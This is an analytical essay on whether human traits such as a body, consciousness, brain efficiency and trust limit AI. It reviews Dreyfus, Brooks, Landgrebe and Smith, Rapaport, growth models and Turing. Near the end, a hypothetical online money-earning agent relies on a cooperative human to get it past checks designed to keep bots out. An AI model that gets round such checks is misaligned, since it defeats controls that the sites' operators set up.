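# Does Human Uniqueness Limit AI? The Arguments from Embodiment, Consciousness, Efficiency and Trust, and How They Have Fared

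## The four claims and how each could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do mental work, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or planning a route. Most of the current argument about its limits concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these programs on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Bakshi (2026), a New Delhi lawyer, writes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that the training produces "representations of statistical regularities in language at scale". Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, work through problems step by step and use tools such as a web browser. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks may be exam questions,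 software faults to repair, or assignments of the kind that lawyers and nurses do at work.

Language models now match or approach human scores on many benchmarks, but some writers expect machines to reach a limit because they lack something people have. Four such traits recur in these arguments: a living body, consciousness, the brain's efficient use of energy and data, and simply being human, which may matter to customers and patients. Each argument is a barrier claim, which holds that some human trait is necessary for a capability, or for its wide use, and that machines can neither have that trait nor replace it.

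### What counts as transformative

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test that can be met in any of three ways. The first is that AI systems can fill every necessary role of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second is that they can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016. The third is that a technology that consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

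The comparison is to a very large change. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers took it to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences. In his chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is still far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale.

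Past income growth provides a benchmark here, though not a definition. Average income in the United States has grown 2.0% a year since about 1880, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). At that pace, income doubles in 35 years and takes about 81 years to rise fivefold. A fivefold rise within a decade would need growth of more than 17% a year.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects on the world, which matters for all four barrier claims. He says explicitly that a system could qualify without human-like consciousness or emotions, and without many human abilities. Transformative AI is therefore an easier target than "human-level" or "general" intelligence, since excellence in a few important fields might be enough. Many barrier arguments concern the harder target. Even if one of them proved that no machine will ever have the full range of human abilities, a machine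 might still transform medicine and engineering.

### The four claims in one form

Each claim fits the same pattern:

1. Humans have trait X.
2. X is necessary for capability C, or for C's wide use.
3. Machines cannot have X, or anything that would do the work of X.

If all three premises are true, either machines will not reach C or people will not use them widely for it, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

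In the embodiment claim, X is a body that senses and acts in the world, and in stronger versions a living body that must keep itself alive. The computer scientist Peter J. Denning currently defends this claim, with human-level intelligence as C. His publisher announced his book *Turing's Mistake* under the headline *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. The book argues that Alan Turing and his contemporaries were wrong in 1950 to believe that human intelligence could exist without a body and so could emerge in software.

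In the consciousness claim, X is subjective experience. The physicist Roger Penrose gave a well-known version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that intelligence requires understanding, understanding requires awareness, and awareness depends on physical processes in the brain that no computation can reproduce.

For the efficiency claim, the trait is how little energy or data humans need. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that computers on present semiconductor technology use orders of magnitude more energy than brains for comparable work. They add that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, because human achievement is collective, and that this multiplies the energy required. They conclude that such a system would probably consume orders of magnitude more energy than highly industrialised nations have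 available. Others make the claim about data instead of energy, noting that a child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs.

The second premise of the trust claim, unlike those of the other claims, is about the use of AI. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the case in *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI*, published in Understanding AI. He grants that AI will eventually be able to do any specific cognitive task, but he still expects people to want human nannies, teachers and lawyers, partly for reasons other than taste. A public defender told him that much of her job is getting suspicious clients to confide in her, and a client could reasonably ask who programmed a chatbot and who can read its logs. A human chief executive's promises carry weight because she can resign in protest, whereas a board could reprogram an AI chief executive. A day later, in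 *How to think like an economist about AI and jobs*, Lee (2024) quoted a commenter who called the article "obvious cope" and suggested that human service would survive mainly for the elite.

The third premise of this last claim is nearly trivial, since a machine cannot be a human being, so the claim depends almost entirely on how strongly people insist on one. The second premise of the embodiment and consciousness claims is open to a general doubt. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that anyone can study, so every trait they share looks like a requirement. Bakshi, who defends a barrier claim of his own, therefore keeps a trait on his list only if any general intelligence would need it. *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the computer Deep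 Blue found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat. Whatever intuition Kasparov needed was therefore not necessary for winning at chess. One game proves nothing about intelligence in general, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a trait is necessary.

### Capability, experience and acceptance

Three questions are easily confused: what an AI system can do, whether it experiences anything, and whether people will accept it. The conclusions of the embodiment, consciousness and efficiency claims are about what AI can do, or what it can do with a practical amount of resources. The trust claim's conclusion is about acceptance, and Lee's version shows that someone can hold it without disputing anything about what AI can do.

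Even when a machine can do a job, its price can keep people from adopting it. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on work in a world of very capable machines, gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people do, but that households do not buy because a human cleaner is cheaper.

The most common mistake is to conclude that AI cannot really do the work because it is not conscious. Consciousness might contribute nothing to performance, and even if it does contribute something, say by bringing scattered information together for a decision, an unconscious process might be able to do that too. A defender of the claim therefore has to show both that consciousness contributes to performance and that nothing else could do the same job. Some theorists try to show both. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, treat intelligence and consciousness as separable.

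The reverse inference also fails, because high scores do not show that a program has conscious experience. A lack of experience could still affect whether people accept a program, even where it does not affect the program's work. For example, a patient may get sound advice from a program and still want a therapist who has felt grief, which would be evidence for the trust claim.

### Strong and weak versions

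Some barrier claims are that machines can never match humans, even in principle, while weaker ones are that machines will do so more slowly, at greater cost, or only in some kinds of work. Writers often switch between the two, and Stiefel and Coggan's phrase, a "significant if not insurmountable barrier", covers both. Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* makes the strong claim about embodiment, reviving the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers are not in the world. A strong claim need not rest on any of the four traits. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, argue that human-level intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them, and that general AI on computers is therefore ruled out "for a priori reasons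 of mathematics".

One clear counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, but testing a claim about speed, cost or scope requires measuring rates, prices and shares.

| Claim | Against the strong version | Against the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | A system without a body solves unfamiliar problems about the physical world as well as skilled people do | Robots do varied work in unfamiliar places at a price that competes with wages |
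| Consciousness | A machine reasons flexibly in new situations, whether or not it is conscious | Machines show no lasting deficit in the tasks that people do with conscious attention |
| Efficiency | AI does the work in question on a power supply that exists | Energy and cost per finished task fall below those of a person |
| Trust | People freely choose machines in roles that supposedly require a human | Buyers stop paying extra for a human once quality is equal |

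The entry for consciousness needs the words "whether or not it is conscious" because there is no agreed test for experience in machines. If a machine reasoned flexibly, a defender could still hold that such reasoning requires consciousness by granting that the machine is conscious. But that would concede that the requirement doesn't stop machines from reasoning flexibly.

A defender can also escape refutation by redefining C after a machine has achieved it, or by shifting from the strong version to the weak one without saying so. Naming the test in advance guards against this. Bakshi attaches five predictions to his theory, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it. Most barrier claims include no such tests.

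Weak versions of the trust claim may even presuppose that AI transforms the economy. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas expects AI to make people richer by making other goods cheap. He expects them to then spend more in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the human element, as in care, teaching, hospitality and craft. He does not claim that labour's share of income will hold up, and he thinks the picture fits rich countries better than poor ones.

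### How a human-only part could limit the whole

Tasks that only humans may do can limit total output, even if machines do everything else. Suppose that a fifth of labour is in such tasks, either because machines fail at them or because customers or the law insist on a human. Machines take over the other four-fifths and can supply as much of it as anyone wants. Suppose too that all output needs both parts in fixed proportion, as every bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. If the displaced workers stay idle, output does not rise, just as extra wheels without extra frames make no more bicycles. If they all move into the human-only tasks, the labour there goes from 20% to 100% of the workforce, and output can rise to at most five times its original level.

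In general, the ceiling is one divided by the human-only share of labour, so a 2% share gives a fiftyfold ceiling. Lee reckons that about half of American jobs cannot be done well over a video call. If robots never filled any of those jobs, the ceiling would be twofold. These figures assume that people in human-only work become no more productive, and a tool that doubled their output would double the ceiling.

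Fixed proportion is the harshest assumption, and real buyers are more flexible. If haircuts stay human and expensive while films and furniture become nearly free, people can buy more films and furniture, and total output grows although the number of haircuts does not. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, and commonly write output as

$$Y = \left[s\,h^{\rho} + (1-s)\,m^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

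where *s* is the human-only share at the start, and *h* and *m* are the amounts of human-only and machine work, as multiples of their starting levels. Let *m* grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the machine term vanishes and output approaches $h \cdot s^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. With *s* at one fifth and every worker moved, so that *h* is 5, the ceiling is 5 at σ = 0 (fixed proportion) and 25 at σ = 0.5. From σ = 1 upwards there is no ceiling.

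The result therefore depends heavily on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 34% of job tasks in the United States could be done remotely. It then modelled what would happen if AI took over all of them and half of the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Output roughly doubled at σ = 0.5 and grew more than tenfold at σ = 10. If the tasks had to be combined in fixed proportion, the gain would be only about a quarter. Epoch AI favours high values, partly because American output fell by only 9.2% between late 2019 and mid-2020, when about a third of workers went remote. This is weak evidence, because people still did the remote work, and nurses and warehouse staff went on working in person. The episode therefore did not test an economy with unlimited remote work and a fixed supply of everything else.

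Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ below 1 across individual tasks, which makes every task a "weak link". If all tasks but one were infinitely abundant, output would equal the quantity of the one that remained. When they project the historical pattern of automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak link. The contrast between the two projections is more informative than either date. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its historical record of which tasks were automated comes from queries to ChatGPT, a step the two economists call heroic.

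A human-only task is a bottleneck only if the rest of the economy cannot grow without it. *We Won't be Missed*, a study of growth under artificial general intelligence, separates bottleneck work from supplementary work, which people may keep for themselves without holding growth back. Live theatre is plausibly supplementary, while a legal requirement that a human approve every new medicine might well be a bottleneck. Trust therefore limits transformation only if people insist on humans in bottleneck work, so a lasting taste for human actors or waiters would not be enough to support the trust claim.

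### The kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can show whether the nature of a trait makes it necessary and can expose a missing premise, but it cannot settle what a particular machine will be able to do next year. The record of past predictions is a rough guide to how far to trust confident statements about what machines will never do, although a run of failed predictions does not refute the next one.

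Experiments can isolate a single factor. Researchers can test a model trained only on text with questions about the physical world that the text didn't answer. They can also give two groups of people identical advice and tell one group that it came from a machine. But the results may not hold in ordinary life. For embodiment, robots working in factories, homes and traffic help show whether they do, as long as someone records how much human help the robots need and what they cost.

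The result of comparing human and AI use of energy and data depends on what the comparison includes. For example, a brain alone uses far less energy than a person does over twenty years of growing up. Acceptance can be tested with surveys, which record what people say they want, or with sales and usage figures, which record what people choose when their own time or money is at stake. But these choices don't always reflect what people prefer, since someone who uses a chatbot at midnight may have preferred a doctor and found none available.

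## Theory: does thinking need a living body?

Writers in philosophy, robotics, linguistics and biology have argued, for largely unrelated reasons, that intelligence needs a body. Most had in mind programs that work quite differently from today's language models, which affects how much of each argument still applies.

### Knowing what matters

The founders of AI hoped to build minds out of explicit facts and rules. Two of them, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, hypothesized that a system that manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who quotes this hypothesis in work written with his brother, spent much of his career attacking it.

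Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of a program that bets on horses. It can weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results, and on those facts alone it might beat the average punter. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and nobody could finish a list of such possibilities. The argument then runs as follows:

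1. A digital computer can use only facts that someone has made explicit.
2. In everyday situations, any of an unlimited number of facts might turn out to matter.
3. If the program examines them all, it never finishes. If it leaves some out in advance, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.
4. People do neither. They keep the possibilities at the edge of awareness, which Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, and recognise the decisive fact when they come across it.

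A second program to decide which facts are relevant would have the same difficulty and need a third program to help it, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their needs start out vague. Someone feels dissatisfied, tries a few things, and learns what she wanted when the feeling goes away. Language posed a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on its context, and the context gets its meaning from the words, so a program that must fix every meaning exactly can never start. People can leave most of the ambiguity alone and resolve only as much as they need.

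Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), traced these abilities to the body. The same haze on an apple looks like moisture to someone who takes the apple for fresh and like dust to someone who takes it for wax. Perception therefore starts from a rough expectation of the whole, which gives the details their meaning. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that this expectation is a readiness of the body. A person learning how silk feels has to learn to move her hand in a certain way and to expect certain sensations. Such skills also transfer between limbs and senses, so she can recognise a rough surface with her hand, foot or even eyes. Dreyfus concluded that recognising patterns is a bodily skill that underlies all intelligent behaviour, and that AI is possible only if someone can build an artificial agent with a body. He thought wheels and mechanical arms controlled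 by a digital computer would not be enough, but he saw no reason in principle why an agent made of sufficiently human-like components should not work.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. The complaint is strongest against Dreyfus's move from the limits of rules to the need for a body. The horse-racing argument makes it plausible that a store of facts with rules for searching it will never be enough, but the need for a body follows only if nothing else could pick out what matters.

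Neural networks are a candidate. Their behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples, so nobody lists the relevant facts for them. A language model also repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word to the context, so it can settle word and context together instead of having to finish one first. These networks run on digital computers, but a chip can switch between discrete states while the program running on it follows no explicit rule about jockeys. Dreyfus's view that digital computers can deal only with determinate facts therefore need not rule out neural networks. He drew the same distinction for people when he warned against confusing the physical level, at which the brain takes in energy, with the level at which a person handles information.

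Dreyfus (1992) kept the chapter on the body in a new edition of his book. Neural networks were popular again by then, and he and his brother argued that a network can generalise from its examples in endless ways, and that to generalise as people do it would have to share human needs and emotions and have a human-like body. This version of the argument has held up best because it does not depend on how the program represents facts. Language models still challenge it. They learn from human writing, which reflects what people find similar, relevant or alarming, so they may be able to pick up human ways of generalising indirectly.

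### Robots that consult the world

In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) went on to argue that learning and skilful action do not require representations in the mind or brain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had used the same main title for a 1991 paper, and had come to a similar view by building robots.

Brooks inferred from evolution that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence. It took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, and a tiny fraction of that time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He therefore built robots with no central map or plan. One layer of control kept the robot from bumping into things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors and kept working even if the layers above it failed. The robot did not need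 an internal model because it could sense the world directly. Brooks expected to reach higher intelligence by adding layers.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that an intelligent agent has to act, perceive the result and act again, but deny that this loop must pass through the physical world. A program can write code, run it and respond to the result, or try out ways of earning money online and drop the ones that don't pay.

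The order of evolution is also weak evidence about what intelligence requires. Language models took a different route, and they write fluent prose and working code although they cannot walk across a room. They did learn from the writings of people with bodies, as a defender of Brooks could point out, and this may explain much of their success. But their reliance on those writings shows only that somebody needed a body at some point, which does not rule out intelligence in a machine without one.

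### What words are about

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to things through the senses. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes by sight can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes" alone.

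The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking him and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, which are all he has. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, by which they meant the relation between words and what speakers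 use them to convey.

Ma and Narayanan call this the most commonly accepted view of models trained on text alone, but they report growing opposition to it. Some researchers have found that such models form internal representations of space and time, and some philosophers argue that these representations can refer to things in the world. Ma and Narayanan leave the dispute open because their argument does not depend on it.

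The octopus thought experiment doesn't show that thinking needs a body, even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning. The octopus lacks any connection between the messages and the islands, but a camera on the beach would provide one. Developers now train many leading models on images as well as text and let them run programs and see the results, so the original argument no longer describes those models. The octopus also had only two people's correspondence to learn from, far less than a language model, which was trained on an enormous amount of text about bears, sticks and weapons. The thought experiment is stronger when the islander asks about a device he has just invented, which no text has ever described. Experiments can test how well models cope with physical situations that are new to them.

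### Thinking in order to stay alive

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela regarded living as a process of cognition. They described a living thing as a system that keeps producing its own parts, a property they called autopoiesis. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made a related claim that is easier to test. He held that rational thought depends on homeostasis, the regulation that keeps temperature, blood sugar and similar conditions within the limits a body can survive. In his view, feelings carry information about the state of the body, and people use them to make decisions. Some of his patients had damage to a part of the frontal lobes that links such feelings to decisions. They did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous choices about work and money.

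Together, these ideas form an argument against thinking machines. An organism can die, so some states of the world are good for it and others bad. This gives it goals and makes some facts matter more to it than others. A program has nothing to lose, so nothing matters to it, and it can at best imitate a creature to which things matter.

Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a very difficult goal, which an organism has to pursue for a long time in a changing environment. In their view, this difficulty is why survival requires intelligence, and a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment would require it too.

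The reply works better against Damasio than against Maturana and Varela, whose claim is close to a definition. If living is cognition, then a bacterium has cognition and a chess computer does not, regardless of what either can do. That may be a good way to use the word, but it doesn't help predict what machines will achieve. Damasio's patients are evidence that people need bodily feelings to decide well, but also that much of what intelligence tests measure survives when feelings no longer guide decisions. A machine may not need the feelings if its developers give it goals and tell it how well it is doing. It might then behave badly in situations they didn't foresee, since it has no needs of its own to fall back on. That would be a serious weakness in an agent left to run by itself, but Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI does not require a machine to have goals of its own.

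### A system that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more sweeping argument, which would rule out general AI even in a robot. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated it in October 2026, four years after the first edition of their book. They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social environment.
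2. A complex system in their sense evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed space of possible states.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. No program can therefore reproduce the behaviour of these systems, and that includes intelligence.

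The third step leans on the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic system, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Formally, let $T$ be the rule that moves the system forward one step and $\mu$ a probability measure that $T$ leaves unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set $A$ of states that satisfies $T^{-1}(A) = A$ has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the states do not divide into separate regions, each with some real chance of containing the system, that it can never leave. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for almost every starting state $x$, and any quantity $f$ with a finite average,

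$$\frac{f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T^2x) + \dots + f(T^{n-1}x)}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; \int f \, d\mu \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

The left side averages over time along one path, and the right side averages over all possible states. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is, over time, equally likely to be anywhere. This no longer holds if the bottle is heated or shaken.

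A gamble they take from the physicist Ole Peters shows how much the two averages can differ. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% a round. If a player starts with $100 and plays two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, as 5% growth implies, but three of the four results are losses. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 0.9, or $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the average has grown to about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents left. Only about one player in seven is ahead. The average is high because it includes a few enormous winnings, which someone who plays alone will probably never get.

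Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A developer trains a model $f$ to keep its average error on $n$ examples low:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer $f(x_i)$ is from the right one, $y_i$. The result is a good estimate of the error on new cases only if those cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that new cases never do, because people and their circumstances keep changing, and that good results in training therefore guarantee nothing about the future.

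Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee disappears, but a model may still perform well without one, and people have no guarantee either. A doctor who qualified before a new disease appeared can often treat it sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith agree that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic events without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. As materialists, they must also hold that some physical process in the brain produces these responses. They still have to show that nothing people build could do the same.

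The gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it completely, because the two factors and a fair coin determine the exact probability of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But in that case non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model, and their argument has to depend on the lack of patterns. Human behaviour clearly has some patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax. The disagreement is then about how much partial models can achieve.

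### Two appeals to computability

Defenders of AI sometimes answer with the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. The theorem also assumes a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the situations people face keep changing and have no fixed boundary.

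This is a good answer to anyone who treats the theorem as a proof that AI will succeed. But shifting situations may still leave a stable function to learn. A remark can call for different replies in different conversations, and a model that receives the whole conversation can give those different replies while computing one fixed function. Whole conversations are longer inputs, however, and the theorem does not show that anyone could gather enough examples of them.

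Another answer comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This idea is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and in the strict form Deutsch intended, it requires a quantum computer. If he is right, a computer could simulate a brain, since a brain is a finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and their surroundings. Nobody can obtain these. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events among many, so it could not predict an open environment.

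The practical objection is hard to fault, since nobody is going to build AI by measuring every particle in a head. The point about trajectories, however, sets a stricter standard for machines than for people. A human life is also a single trajectory, and people cannot predict an open environment either. If a simulation responded to each new event as the original person would have, it would be as intelligent as that person, even if it could not predict what would happen next week.

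Landgrebe and Smith argue that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice, which they say is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, had pressed for this distinction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), his reply to the first edition of their book. He noted that "cannot" could mean either that no mathematical method known today will work or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claimed the second and compared their result to the halting problem, Turing's proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. But Turing's proof derives a contradiction, and Rapaport found no such derivation in the book. To rule out new mathematics, Landgrebe and Smith cited the size of the advance required and the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner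 Heisenberg. Rapaport replied that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

He also noticed that the book almost defines complex systems as systems that nobody can model for prediction. This makes the third step true by definition, but leaves it doubtful whether the brain, or thinking, is such a system. A textbook the book cites takes the opposite view and describes complex systems as algorithmic.

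The 2026 paper does not mention Rapaport, but its emphasis on models that nobody can obtain is close to the weaker claim he was willing to consider. A practical obstacle might last forever. To show that this one will, Landgrebe and Smith would need evidence about how modelling has progressed and where it has stopped, which the definition of a complex system cannot provide.

### Must a machine copy the brain?

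The book held that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport disputes this premise, comparing Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder could be long enough. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how something works inside, from simulation, which need only give the same results, and argues that simulation is enough for AI. He adds that there is no standard human brain to copy and that people with very different brains can do the same job, so a machine would only have to come within the range of human ability.

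Landgrebe and Smith now defend the premise by arguing that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because illness or drugs can badly impair a brain by disrupting only part of it. But this shows only that brains need their parts, not that other intelligent systems need the same ones. An electric car runs without the spark plugs that a petrol engine needs. Similarly, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, one mental skill, without a brain.

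Rapaport also questions how accurate a model has to be. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith asked for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport would instead compare the two by their total number of serious accidents. Partial models may even be an advantage. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that any thinker has to ignore most of the world to act at all. Similarly, a balloonist does better without a description of every atom in the balloon.

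So a machine can match a person's performance without modelling her brain. But Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that anyone can model the behaviour. They say conversation and improvisation keep producing situations that no sample of the past contains. They predict that on constantly renewed tests, machines will not cope with word sequences that were not in their training data, and they attribute many of today's high benchmark scores to leaked answers. How well machines handle new problems will show whether this part of their case is right.

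In 2023 Rapaport thought that language models did not really understand anything and that general AI would need to combine them with programs that reason explicitly. He argues only that nobody has proved general AI impossible. Even a machine that falls well short of that could matter a great deal. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, say in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

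### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan draw four abilities from five established definitions of intelligence: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They say that any agent with all four is intelligent by every one of the definitions. Only prediction is possible without grounding, as language models' success at predicting text shows. An agent with a goal has to rank some states above others, and the ranking must come from something outside the symbols. To learn about causes, it has to act in an environment with consistent rules and observe what changes. It can learn from experience only if something tells it which results were better. None of this requires the environment to be physical, so they conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body.

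This conclusion's claim that a body is unnecessary is better supported than its claim that grounding is necessary. If the four abilities together are enough for intelligence and a system without a body can have them all, then a body is unnecessary. But grounding might be unnecessary too, because some other set of abilities might also be enough. Ma and Narayanan defend the need for grounding by noting that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but that rules out only one alternative. Even if grounding is necessary, the requirement would hardly hold back current systems, because Ma and Narayanan count human ratings of a chatbot's answers as a source of grounding and leave open whether plain text might be one too.

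Their definition partly assumes the conclusion. They treat feelings, consciousness and the ability to form new goals as human properties that intelligence does not require, a claim Damasio would dispute. They also describe intelligence as mastery of one's environment and let that environment be digital, so their definition does not require physical skill. Dreyfus would object that the four abilities all presuppose a sense of what is relevant, which he thought only a body could give.

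The definitions they started from are not biased, however. One of them, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". It doesn't mention bodies, but a wide range of environments would presumably include kitchens and building sites, where an agent that can act only online would score lower. On this definition, a system without a body could be intelligent, but less so than a person.

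A working example would settle the issue under almost any definition. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that surpass people at chess and Go, but those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike the everyday situations that Dreyfus thought computers could not handle. For open-ended work, they offer a thought experiment in which a language model with tools and a memory has to earn a certain amount of money on the internet by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, tracks which pay best, and does more of those. They argue that such an agent, "if implemented optimally", could handle arbitrarily complex tasks as well as a person, but that condition comes close to assuming what they set out to show. The agent comes up with all the ideas, but it relies on a cooperative human, and therefore on a living body, to transfer money, verify its identity and get it past checks designed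 to keep bots out.

Ma and Narayanan think a program could learn how physical objects behave from images and sound, given enough data and computing power. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient, and that experience through a body may be the only practical way. They even expect AI to become intelligent with a body first, because a sufficiently rich digital world is so hard to build. This is a weak version of the embodiment claim, about the time and resources learning takes, and it applies much more to cooking and plumbing than to software or law.

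## Theory: does intelligence need consciousness?

A machine that learned about the world without a body might still experience nothing. People have argued since the first electronic computers about whether that would matter, but several of the best-known arguments are not about what such a machine could do.

### A sonnet from felt emotion

In a 1949 lecture, published in the *British Medical Journal* as *The mind of mechanical man*, the University of Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine would not equal a brain unless its own thoughts and feelings led it to write a sonnet or compose a concerto. It could not do so by arranging symbols by chance, and it would have to know that it had written the work. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

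Alan Turing, who worked at the same university as Jefferson, replied that he saw no reason to draw the line at sonnets, though a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he and Jefferson then attended two seminars on mind and machine in Manchester that autumn and winter. Jefferson gave Turing a copy of his lecture, which Turing marked in pencil and answered in the paper in which he proposed the Turing test.

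Turing (1950) argued that, on the most extreme version of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, yet people politely assume that everyone thinks. Turing then imagined an oral examination in which the examiner asks the machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. It agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain such answers as "an easy contrivance".

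Jefferson had demanded that a machine write a sonnet and that it do so out of feeling. Turing's examination tests the first demand much more thoroughly than a finished poem does, but it can't show that the machine meets the second. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before finding out how well a machine could converse.

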